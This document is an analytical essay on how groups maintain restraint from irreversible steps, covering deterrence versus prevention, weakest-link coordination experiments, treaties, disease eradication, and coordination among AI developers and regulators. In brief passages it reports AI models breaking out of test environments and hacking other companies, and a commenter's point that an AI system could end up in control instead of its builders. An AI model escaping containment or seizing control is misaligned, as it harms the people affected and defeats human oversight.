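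Officials could also use the power to block to delay a rival's product, protect a favoured company or hide their own misconduct. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the *Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The judge reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage free speech, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear annihilation. That comparison was sensible, but the same reasoning could justify censoring almost anything officials call catastrophic, and the public can't check their claim without seeing the censored material.

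Blocking one magazine gained little time. The order lasted about six months, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The *Progressive* then printed its article.

Many laws that look preventive also rely on punishment. A licensing requirement works only by threatening a penalty, unless something like joint custody makes it physically impossible to proceed without a licence. Its advantage is that the authorities can punish an unlicensed experiment before anyone has been hurt, when the responsible person is easier to identify and can still pay the fine. But licensing does little to stop someone who is willing to go to prison, unless inspectors find the experiment in time.

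### The American AI bills of late 2026

American politicians are divided over how to control the most advanced AI systems. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts doubt that current law is strong enough. Few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent does damage, and the developer and the customer can each blame the other. This uncertainty lowers q, the chance of liability, which weakens deterrence even for harms that a company could afford.

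Some bills would mainly strengthen liability. One from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Criminal penalties partly avoid the judgment-proof problem, because executives can go to prison even if their company has no money left. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

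Other proposals would let the government intervene before a disaster. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
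| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act draft combines prevention and punishment most fully. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The draft would also introduce civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

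The government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. Representative Jacobs notes in the announcement that AI models have already broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Testing only at release would have been too late to prevent this. The draft would also let the regulator limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

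Most of these measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, a serious weakness in a law meant to prevent irreversible steps. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but officials can stop a dangerous model only if they know about it, and the evaluators best placed to warn them might not have started work yet.

Testing also depends on having enough qualified staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a critique of an earlier framework, warns that a testing requirement has little force if the government's evaluators can't keep up with new models. It treats liability as the backstop that would give the other obligations consequences, but says the framework states liability only as a principle and leaves a workable standard for later.

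None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. That protects against a federal regulator that is too lenient, but if any one state could in effect stop a release nationally, the most cautious state would decide for the whole country. This could be acceptable for a model that might cause a catastrophe, but it would be far too cautious for most models.

A weak preventive law can be worse than none if it replaces powers the government already has. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

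### A rule for choosing

A group choosing between preventing defection and punishing it can first estimate the worst harm the defection could plausibly cause. It should then multiply the share of that harm the actor could pay for by the chance that a court would make them pay.

If the result is close to one and money could compensate the victims, the group should let people act and punish them for any harm. If it is much lower, but the same carelessness would usually cause smaller accidents first, the group should add compulsory insurance and large penalties for near misses. If it is close to zero and no warning is likely, the group should prevent the step. The group should also prevent it if even one capable actor would accept or escape the punishment, however rich that actor is.

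Prevention should cover only the irreversible step and the preparations that lead directly to it, and an independent court should be able to review each refusal quickly. If the group can't physically block the step, it should penalise the earliest preparation it can reliably detect. With the cooling aerosols, the group would punish a nation for building an undeclared fleet of aircraft, before it had sprayed anything.

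## Keeping every participant in: restraint as a weakest-link good

Penalties and licences have to reach every actor who could take the step, because a single actor left out could take it alone. Most shared benefits don't require everyone to take part. If one of twenty towns keeps polluting a lake, the other nineteen can still make it much cleaner.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways individual contributions can combine into a shared benefit. Here xᵢ is what participant i contributes and X is the amount everyone gets.

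| How contributions combine | Amount everyone gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N | Cutting pollution |
| Minimum ("weakest link") | X = min(x₁, …, x_N) | Dykes around a low island |
| Maximum ("best shot") | X = max(x₁, …, x_N) | Searching for a cure |

*Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) retells Hirshleifer's example of a flat island with no government, where each citizen builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. If the sea comes over any one dyke, it floods the whole island, so the lowest dyke determines everybody's protection.

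Collective restraint works like the dykes because the forbidden act works like the search for a cure, where one success is enough. Let aᵢ be 1 if actor i takes the step and 0 if they refrain. The step happens if the largest of these numbers is 1, so restraint is

R = 1 − max(a₁, …, a_N) = min(1 − a₁, …, 1 − a_N).

The last expression is the minimum of everyone's individual restraint. (A free driver relies on the same maximum.)

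A weakest-link standard is hard for a large group to meet. The United Nations has 193 member states. If each had a 99% chance of holding back, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would hold back would be 0.99^193, or about 14%.

| Participants | All hold back if each is 99% reliable | Reliability each needs for a 90% chance that all hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 97.9% |
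| 20 | 82% | 99.5% |
| 193 | 14% | 99.95% |

Few steps are ones that all 193 states could take, and states that watch one another probably don't decide independently, so the real odds of restraint holding may be better than this. But a government that is 99% reliable would look trustworthy to its neighbours, and among 193 such governments at least one would still probably break the restraint.

People and countries can protect themselves against some threats. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, points out that an islander could build a dyke around their own land and ignore the neighbours. Similarly, a country could use vaccines and border controls against a virus that someone else released, though they might not work. It could not protect itself in this way if another country cooled the planet.

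### Assurance or temptation

An actor who wants restraint to succeed may still abandon it for fear that someone else will. Brooks reproduces a textbook example in which two participants can each give up 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 if both do. The table applies the same numbers to two laboratories deciding whether to refrain from a dangerous project. The last column adds a prize worth 2 for a laboratory that goes ahead alone.

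| The other laboratory | Your payoff if you refrain | Your payoff if you act | Your payoff if you act and there is a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Acts | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Without the prize, this is an assurance problem, with one equilibrium in which both laboratories refrain and another in which both act. Neither laboratory wants to act if the other refrains, so each needs only enough confidence that the other will refrain. In this example, refraining is the better choice if that probability is above 50%.

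Each participant needs more confidence in the others when the group is larger. If successful restraint is worth twice what each of 193 states gives up by refraining, a state gains by refraining only if it thinks each of the others is at least 99.6% likely to refrain. If success were worth ten times what each state gives up, the figure would still be 98.8%. A little doubt about every other state can therefore lead a cautious government to abandon restraint.

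With the prize, the laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by acting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual action. Reassurance makes matters worse, because a laboratory that is sure its rival will refrain can expect to win the prize. A sanction that reduced a lone defector's payoff by more than 1 would turn the dilemma back into an assurance problem.

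Neither version covers someone who believes the step is good for everyone. Proof that all the others will refrain doesn't reassure that person, who thinks restraint means missing a benefit. The remedies for the unilateralist's curse apply to this case instead.

### Experiments on the weakest link

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested whether people can coordinate when nobody has a reason to cheat. Each participant chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and received, in dollars,

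0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

| Your choice | Lowest choice is 7 | Lowest choice is 4 | Lowest choice is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Everyone does best if everyone chooses 7. But choosing 1 guarantees 70 cents, while choosing 7 can pay as little as 10 cents. If each of the others chooses either 7 or 1, choosing 7 pays more on average only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above 50%. In a group of sixteen, each of the other fifteen would have to be more than 95% likely to choose 7.

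All seven large groups, which had 14 to 16 members, failed. From the fourth round on, at least one member of every group chose 1. But twelve of fourteen fixed pairs reached 7. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* combines the results after five rounds of these and similar experiments.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
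|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Most of the decline in coordination came from adding a third person to a pair. Pairs also had to stay together, since people who met a new partner each round failed to coordinate on 7.

Past success didn't keep the large groups choosing high numbers either. When Van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of choosing a high number, people soon chose 7. When they restored the cost, the groups went back to choosing low numbers, even though they had just seen that everyone could choose 7.

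The game models precautions, such as how well each laboratory guards a virus, better than it models a single irreversible act. Precautions come in degrees, and people can relax them gradually after seeing others do so, whereas a lone defector who releases the virus ends the game in one round. In either case, the experiments show that restraint can fail even when everyone wants it and no one stands to gain from its failure.

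### What restores coordination

Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reviewed the experiments that followed and concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Groups did better when high numbers cost less or success paid more. Letting people talk first usually helped too, as did playing more rounds for smaller stakes, so that players risked less money each time they tried a high number. Real groups often have several of these advantages.

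That is encouraging for airlines and orchestras, but some of the remedies depend on being able to fail and try again, which a group can't do when a step is irreversible. Its members can still talk, and talking helps more when they have to stand by what they say. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) let participants announce their intentions while committing to them a little at a time, which raised earnings more than several kinds of non-binding talk did. Governments could do something similar by giving up a capability in matched stages, with inspections after each.

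Weber found that a large group can sometimes succeed if it starts small. He began with two people, let them settle on a high number, and then added others until there were twelve. In nine sessions, the newcomers knew what the group had chosen so far. Three of these groups stayed at 7 as they grew to twelve, and two others kept their lowest choice at 3 or above for at least two rounds with twelve members. All five groups that began with twelve people fell to 1, as did all three groups whose newcomers hadn't seen the earlier choices.

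In a related experiment, Weber let four participants act as managers and decide when to add people to their groups. All four expanded too fast at first, but two started again more slowly and succeeded. A treaty could likewise begin with a few states and admit others as they see it working. However, a state waiting to join can still take the forbidden step, whereas people waiting to join Weber's groups couldn't affect the outcome.

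The most successful remedy has the same limitation. Riedl and colleagues used Van Huyck's payoffs but let people choose whom to interact with, and both sides had to agree. People who chose high numbers excluded those who chose low ones, who soon raised their numbers to get back in. Groups of 8 and even 24 reached 7 and stayed there. Earnings were 40% to 60% higher than in groups that couldn't choose their partners.

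Exclusion worked because it cost the excluded person money and protected everyone else from that person's low number. States can make a defector lose money by refusing to trade with it, but they can't protect themselves this way if its aerosols or self-copying probes affect them anyway.

### Paying for the weakest participant

Suppose that, of 193 states, 192 are each 99.99% likely to hold back and one is 50% likely. The chance that all 193 hold back is 49%. Making the 192 perfectly reliable would raise it to 50%, while making the remaining one 90% reliable would raise it to 88%. Rich states therefore have a selfish reason to help a poor one that lacks the money or staff to guard a dangerous stock.

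In *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007) set out a model with the same structure as Vicary and Sandler's (2002). Two countries divide their wealth between consumption and protection, and the lower level of protection applies to both. The table uses a simple case in which a country's welfare is √(consumption × protection). The rich country starts with 80 units of wealth and the poor one with 10.

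| Arrangement | Protection | Rich country consumes | Poor country consumes | Welfare, rich | Welfare, poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 5 | 75 | 5 | 19.4 | 5.0 |
| Rich country gives 20 in money | 15 | 45 | 15 | 26.0 | 15.0 |
| Rich country builds protection for both | 20 | 40 | 10 | 28.3 | 14.1 |

Without aid, the poor country can afford only 5 units of protection, and the rich country would waste money by building more. Giving away a quarter of its wealth leaves the rich country better off, even though it doesn't care about the poor country's welfare. Building the poor country's protection directly is even better for the rich country, because none of the aid is spent on consumption, but the poor country would prefer the money. If the poor country had started with at least a third of the total wealth, the rich country would have had no reason to give it anything.

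Vicary and Sandler showed that money can leave both countries better off than aid in kind when the two are equally efficient at producing the protection. Lei and colleagues found that the form of aid made a difference in experiments with New Zealand students, although theory predicted that it wouldn't in the cases they tested. Money produced more protection when the pair's wealth was split 6.25 to 3.75, and aid in kind produced more when it was split 8.25 to 1.75. Rich players who could choose preferred to give in kind under both splits, even where this wasn't in their interest.

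For a virus repository, aid in kind would mean installing locks and training guards. This seems safer than giving cash when the government has more urgent uses for the money, but the donor also has to keep the equipment working after installing it.

Aid works best when the weak participant is willing but unable to do its part. If it is able but unwilling, paying it for restraint rewards its threat to defect, and other states may start making the same threat.

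### Treaties that wait for everyone

A state that fears being the only one to refrain can sign a treaty that takes effect only when everyone has joined. In the example of the two laboratories, a laboratory that signs such an agreement gets 1 if the other also signs and 0 if it doesn't. It can no longer get −1, so it loses nothing by signing.

*Earth stewardship* applies a milder version of this idea to climate policy, citing the economist Scott Barrett. It explains that the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem if each nation prefers to do its part provided that most others commit to theirs. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, added a threat to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Participation by most countries is a sensible condition for cutting emissions, because emissions add up, but it does not protect against a step that one state can take alone.

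Full participation is hard to reach, however, because each state can hold up the treaty. If 193 states are each 99% likely to ratify, the treaty has only a 14% chance of taking effect. Requiring only 190 ratifications would raise the chance to 87%, but would leave up to three states free to act. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years later it still isn't in force.

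The clause also does not enforce compliance once the treaty takes effect. A state that expects a private gain from defecting could ratify to bind its rivals and then cheat, so the treaty would still need inspections and sanctions.

### Smallpox and polio

Disease eradication is a weakest-link problem, because one country that keeps harbouring a virus can reinfect the rest. The world has solved it for only one human disease, smallpox. Barrett (2007) estimates in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that the benefits of eradication exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1. In theory, free riding shouldn't have been a problem, either among the countries that had to eliminate the disease or among the donors that helped those too poor to do so. Yet the campaign struggled to raise money. *Smallpox and Global Governance* attributes this partly to rich countries each hoping that others would pay, and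 quotes the judgment in the campaign's own history that success "was never a certainty".

The weakest participant may also have good reasons for its lack of interest. In Ethiopia, famine was a much bigger problem than the mild form of smallpox that was circulating, according to *Towards the endgame and beyond*. Fighting smallpox there was worth more to the world than to Ethiopia, so outsiders had reason to bear the cost.

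The campaign against polio began in 1988 and was supposed to take 12 years. *Challenges to global measles eradication* noted that the campaign was nearing the end of its third decade, and that its missed deadlines and cost overruns had made donors wary of taking on measles. In 2025 wild polio was still circulating in Pakistan and Afghanistan.

Part of the difference is biological. Smallpox gave nearly everyone it infected a visible rash, so health workers could find outbreaks and vaccinate around them. Most people with polio have no symptoms, and the live vaccine can occasionally give rise to a virus that spreads. Shared restraint is likewise easier to maintain when breaches are easy to see, as nuclear explosions are, and harder when they look like ordinary research.

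Incentives also weaken as success approaches. *Towards the endgame and beyond* explains that when a disease becomes rare, people may fear the vaccine more than the infection, and those who refuse it make up a growing share of the people who can still catch the disease. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* finds that funding gaps are a particular threat in the last stage, when the disease is rarely a national priority.

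Sometimes the last country with a disease would be better off not eliminating it. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* distinguishes this from the case where every country would eliminate the disease if it trusted the others to do so. Trust is enough when all countries are willing, but a last country that would be better off keeping the disease needs a payment or a penalty.

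Restraint is harder than eradication in one respect. Countries could stop vaccinating and keep the savings once smallpox was gone, but they have to refrain from an irreversible step indefinitely. The longer nothing happens, the more the precautions look like a waste of money.

### AI developers' conditional restraint

Companies developing advanced AI often make their restraint depend on what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic likewise won't promise to follow some of its recommendations for the industry unless others do.

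These conditions make sense in an assurance problem, where a party that refrains alone gives something up and may achieve nothing. But they can also lead one defection to trigger others. Suppose each of five developers would create an independent 1% risk of catastrophe by dropping its safeguards. If only one does so, the total risk is 1%, but if the other four respond by dropping theirs, it rises to 4.9%. Each can truthfully say that it added only about one percentage point.

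Restraint also depends on what each company does by default when it can't tell what its rivals are doing. Companies that will stop only once they see proof that their rivals have stopped will keep racing, while companies that will hold back unless they see proof that their rivals have gone ahead will keep holding back.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, arguing that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not call for a pause. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

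They disagreed about what should follow. John Schulman of Thinking Machines preferred that the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government intervened. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a planned approach would be better than a panicked one.

### Whether the companies could slow down together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may be necessary, but that any laboratory slowing down alone would put itself at too great a disadvantage. A lone laboratory would face that disadvantage in an assurance problem as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. The difference is whether a company would still race if it knew that all its rivals had stopped.

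The answer depends on how dangerous the company thinks winning would be. Suppose that being first is worth 100 if it goes well, that it goes badly with probability p at a cost of 1,000, and that mutual restraint is worth 0. Racing against rivals who have stopped is then worth

100(1 − p) − 1,000p,

which is negative if p is above about 9%. A company that puts the risk at 20% needs only assurance, while one that puts it at 5% is tempted to cheat. The most optimistic company is therefore the hardest to keep in, as under the unilateralist's curse.

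*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that rational actors would cheat on a pause however dangerous they thought the technology was. States usually keep agreements because cheating would lose them future cooperation, but the first to build a superintelligent system might never need anyone's cooperation again. The essay adds that dangerous research can look just like safe research, so nobody could verify a pause. It also argues that the worst outcome of pausing is permanent subordination to a state that cheated, while the worst outcome of cheating is a limited penalty if caught.

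A commenter replies that the cheat may lose too, because the AI system could end up in control instead of the country that built it. The author answers that this makes victory a gamble, but that nobody could verify a pause, and it would still leave AI development to the most reckless. The concern about recklessness is serious, but the essay's comparison of worst cases includes only the penalty for getting caught, not the possibility that cheating succeeds and kills the cheat. Verification may also be easier than the author suggests. The commenter proposes banning advanced chip factories and giant data centres, which are hard to hide, though the author doubts that limits on computing power would catch every breakthrough.

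Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why coordinating a pause is supposed to be hard. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all say that AI poses a huge risk, and they are rich, capable and well connected. Grace doubts that they have really tried to agree on a pause, and sees no obvious reason why China's leader couldn't be persuaded.

The experiments give Grace some support, since very small groups coordinate far better than large ones, and people who can talk do better than people who can't. But even groups of three often failed in the weakest-link game, and four chief executives can't bind companies elsewhere. Grace also says little about how the leaders would check on one another, beyond suggesting that they could work it out.

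However, slowing down is more forgiving than most weakest-link problems. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) describes cases between the sum and the minimum, in which the smallest contribution counts most but the others still count for something. If the leading companies slow down and a distant rival doesn't, the leaders still gain the time the rival needs to catch up. MIRI estimated this at about six months for a pause by the United States alone.

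That time is most useful if people know what they are trying to avoid. Climate experiments suggest that groups cooperate to stay below a dangerous threshold if they know where it is. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* estimates that uncertainty about its position may have to fall to between 10% and 30% of the threshold's value. Nobody can locate the point at which AI becomes uncontrollable nearly that precisely, so each company can believe that its next model won't cross it.

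Companies that try to coordinate may also break the law. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. The suit complicates Schulman's preference for voluntary mechanisms, because a private agreement to slow down can look like a cartel even when its purpose is safety.

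A legal requirement would avoid that problem and assure each American company that its domestic rivals were bound too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If these waits stopped all progress and foreign rivals kept going, two waits of 90 days would use up a six-month lead. The lead would probably shrink by less than that, since companies could keep working with their older models. Even so, a rule that applied in only one country would become harder to defend with each wait it imposed.

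## What changes when the means become cheap

A legal waiting period can slow advanced AI because only a few companies can afford to build it. Cost also limits who can cool the planet or make a virus. If costs fall, more people can act, but how much this weakens collective restraint depends on whether each person decides only once whether to act or keeps reconsidering.

### If everyone decides once

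In the basic model of the curse, each of N naive actors decides only once, so someone takes a bad step whenever the largest overestimate of its value is greater than the harm it would do.

| Actors (N) | Largest error, on average | Somebody takes a step with V = −3 | Somebody takes a step with V = −4 | Somebody takes a step with V = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.3% | 0.03% | practically never |
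| 100 | 2.5 | 13% | 0.3% | practically never |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 74% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | practically always | 27% | 0.3% |

Going from ten actors to 1,000 only about doubles the largest error, but that is enough to change the chance that someone takes a step with V = −3 from very unlikely to likely. Much worse steps remain fairly unlikely, because almost nobody makes a large enough error to take them.

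That safety depends on errors following a bell curve, which makes extreme misjudgements very rare. If errors instead followed a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails, with the same standard deviation, the chance that at least one of 1,000 actors would take a step with V = −5 would be 35% instead of 0.03%. Real opinions may well have fat tails, since a few people hold beliefs that hardly anybody shares.

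Even a large group of actors could keep the risk low if nearly all of them were careful. In the model where good and bad steps are equally common, the best action threshold rises from 1.84 for twenty actors to only about 3.2 for 1,000. An actor exactly at the higher threshold would be about 99% confident that the step was good, and the chance that any of the 1,000 takes a step with V = −1 would be about 1%. If just ten of them follow the naive rule instead, that chance rises to at least 82%.

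### If everyone keeps deciding

During a long reflection, every actor can reconsider each year. Let p be the chance that any one actor takes the step in a given year, and assume that it is small, constant and independent across actors and years. The chance that restraint lasts T years is then

(1 − p)^(NT) ≈ exp(−NpT),

and its half-life, the time after which it has a 50% chance of having failed, is about 0.69/(Np). If p is 1 in 10,000, the half-life is 693 years for ten actors, 69 years for a hundred and seven years for a thousand. For 10,000 actors it is about eight months.

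In this model, restraint lasts a tenth as long with ten times as many actors. The formula doesn't include how harmful the step is, although people would presumably be less willing to take a more harmful one, which would lower p. The model covers any reason for acting, including malice, accidents and honest mistakes.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses this model to ask how long a civilisation would last if individuals could end it. He counts only about two people with that power today, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilisation to have a half-life of at least 1,000 years, each leader's chance of using that power would have to be below 0.035% a year.

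Biotechnology could give many more people the power to end civilisation. Sotos found that almost 180,000 people wrote or co-wrote five or more papers about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If 10,000 people gained this power, and each had a one in ten million chance per year of using it, the risk would reach 1% within ten years. He also imagines hospitals employing a million people to write custom viruses for cancer patients. Keeping the ten-year risk to 1% would then require an annual chance below one in a billion per person, which he thinks may be impossible "given human nature".

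These figures show how sensitive survival is to the number of actors, but they aren't forecasts. Sotos chose the values of p for illustration, and he acknowledges that far fewer people are engineering organisms than have written about the techniques. He also assumes that a civilisation-ending technology exists and never fails.

Sotos describes his survival times as a best case for any given average p, because differences between actors would shorten them. But uncertainty about a rate that all the actors share would lengthen them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of 10,000 actors would ever take the step, and a 50% chance that each has an annual risk of 2 in 10,000. The average p is still 1 in 10,000, but restraint has a 50% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 0.005% if p is known to be 1 in 10,000. Years without a defection are therefore some evidence that p is low, although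 they are weaker evidence about people who have only just gained the capability.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Making an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines a world where a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make one. Most people would never want to destroy a city, but he thinks it plausible that in that world hundreds of people would each destroy at least one.

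A government could try to keep the method secret by banning research in nuclear physics. But physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Bostrom suggests that someone who opposed the ban might then publish the secret, perhaps because they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. This would be an instance of the unilateralist's curse and would give the method to people who wanted to cause harm.

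Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

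The more harm one use of a technology can do, the harder the technology can be to use and still be this dangerous. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the result is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it is a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

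He also describes vulnerabilities that don't depend on large numbers of people having a dangerous capability:

- A few powerful actors might have strong incentives to use a destructive technology, as two nuclear states would if whichever struck first could disarm the other.
- Many people might each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as with a much worse version of global warming.
- A technology might have a hidden danger, so that even a well-coordinated group would go ahead and be wrong.

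The remedies for the curse would do little about any of these, or about people who want a disaster.

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson is more sceptical in a response also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He doubts that small groups are becoming more able to damage the world with bombs, germs, computer hacking or other means, and has yet to see data showing such a trend over time. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the danger is already growing, but a weaker reply to the hypothesis itself, because one sufficiently destructive invention could change the situation without any earlier trend.

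### From falling costs to more actors

Roodman and Bye (2026), of the AI research group Epoch AI, estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. This decline starts at 75-fold a year and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall decline at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites other estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold.

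How many new actors this would create depends on how many people have budgets just below the current cost. As an illustration, suppose that budgets follow a power law, so that the number of people and organisations able to pay at least c is proportional to c^(−1.5). If the cost of the step falls 13-fold, the number able to pay rises by a factor of

13^1.5 ≈ 47.

The number of actors would then grow while the group was trying to maintain restraint. Sotos derives a formula for this. If restraint would have a half-life of H years with a fixed number of actors, and that number instead grows continuously at rate r, the half-life falls to

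ln(1 + rH)/r.

The table starts with ten actors and a p of 1 in 10,000. The 1.9-fold decline is roughly the historical rate for DNA sequencing. Roodman and Bye say sequencing became cheaper a quarter as fast as AI has.

| Annual fall in cost | Annual growth in the number able to pay | Half-life of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 693 years |
| 1.9-fold | 2.6-fold | 6.8 years |
| 5-fold | 11-fold | 3.1 years |
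| 13-fold | 47-fold | 2.1 years |

How fast costs fall matters less than whether they keep falling. A decline as fast as that of DNA sequencing costs cuts the half-life from centuries to less than seven years, and the much faster decline of AI costs shortens it by less than another five years.

None of these growth rates could last long. Starting from ten actors, 47-fold annual growth would include everybody on Earth in a little over five years. An irreversible step may also require equipment, materials and practical skill, which the cost of a benchmark score doesn't include. If AI can replace only half of the cost of such a step and the other half never falls, the total can't fall by more than half, and the number of actors able to pay would rise less than threefold in all, rather than 47-fold every year.

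Cheap AI therefore matters most for steps that are mainly thinking, such as working out a dangerous method and publishing it. Cooling the planet would still require aircraft and enormous amounts of material, even if planning were free. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's essay similarly argues that the full cost of ordinary work includes failed attempts and checking, so it probably falls much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score.

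### The lag of open-weight models

Only a few companies can build the most capable AI models, but others soon release open-weight models of similar ability, which anyone can download. To measure the delay, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a combined index. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

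Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a delay of about four months on two measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer delay for cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

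If a company restricts access to a new model after finding that it has a dangerous ability, the restriction may therefore protect the world for only a few months. That time could still be valuable, for example for fixing software flaws before attackers can find them. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach the same scores earlier with private models, so defenders with access to those models could have longer.

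Releasing a model's weights is itself an irreversible step that one developer can take alone.

AI systems could also become actors in their own right. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future. Most will have no access to anything that could cause an irreversible disaster, and copies of one model will share many of their errors, so they shouldn't each be counted as an independent actor. Counting them that way, with a p of 1 in 10,000, would give restraint an absurd half-life of under two minutes. But if a widely used model had a tendency to take a dangerous step, its copies would have a huge number of opportunities to do so.

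### Better judgement and better defence

The technology that makes a step cheaper could also help people judge it. If errors have a standard deviation of σ instead of 1, a naive actor takes a step with V = −1 with probability 1 − F(1/σ). To keep the risk that at least one actor takes the step at 5%, errors have to shrink to about a quarter of their original size (σ ≈ 0.26) with 1,000 actors, and to about a fifth with a million.

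Accuracy therefore doesn't have to improve much to keep up with a growing number of sincere actors who each decide once. But becoming four times as accurate is already hard, and advice from AI may leave the actors with the same mistakes. In the repeated model, p has to fall as fast as N rises. Better judgement also doesn't stop people who want to cause harm.

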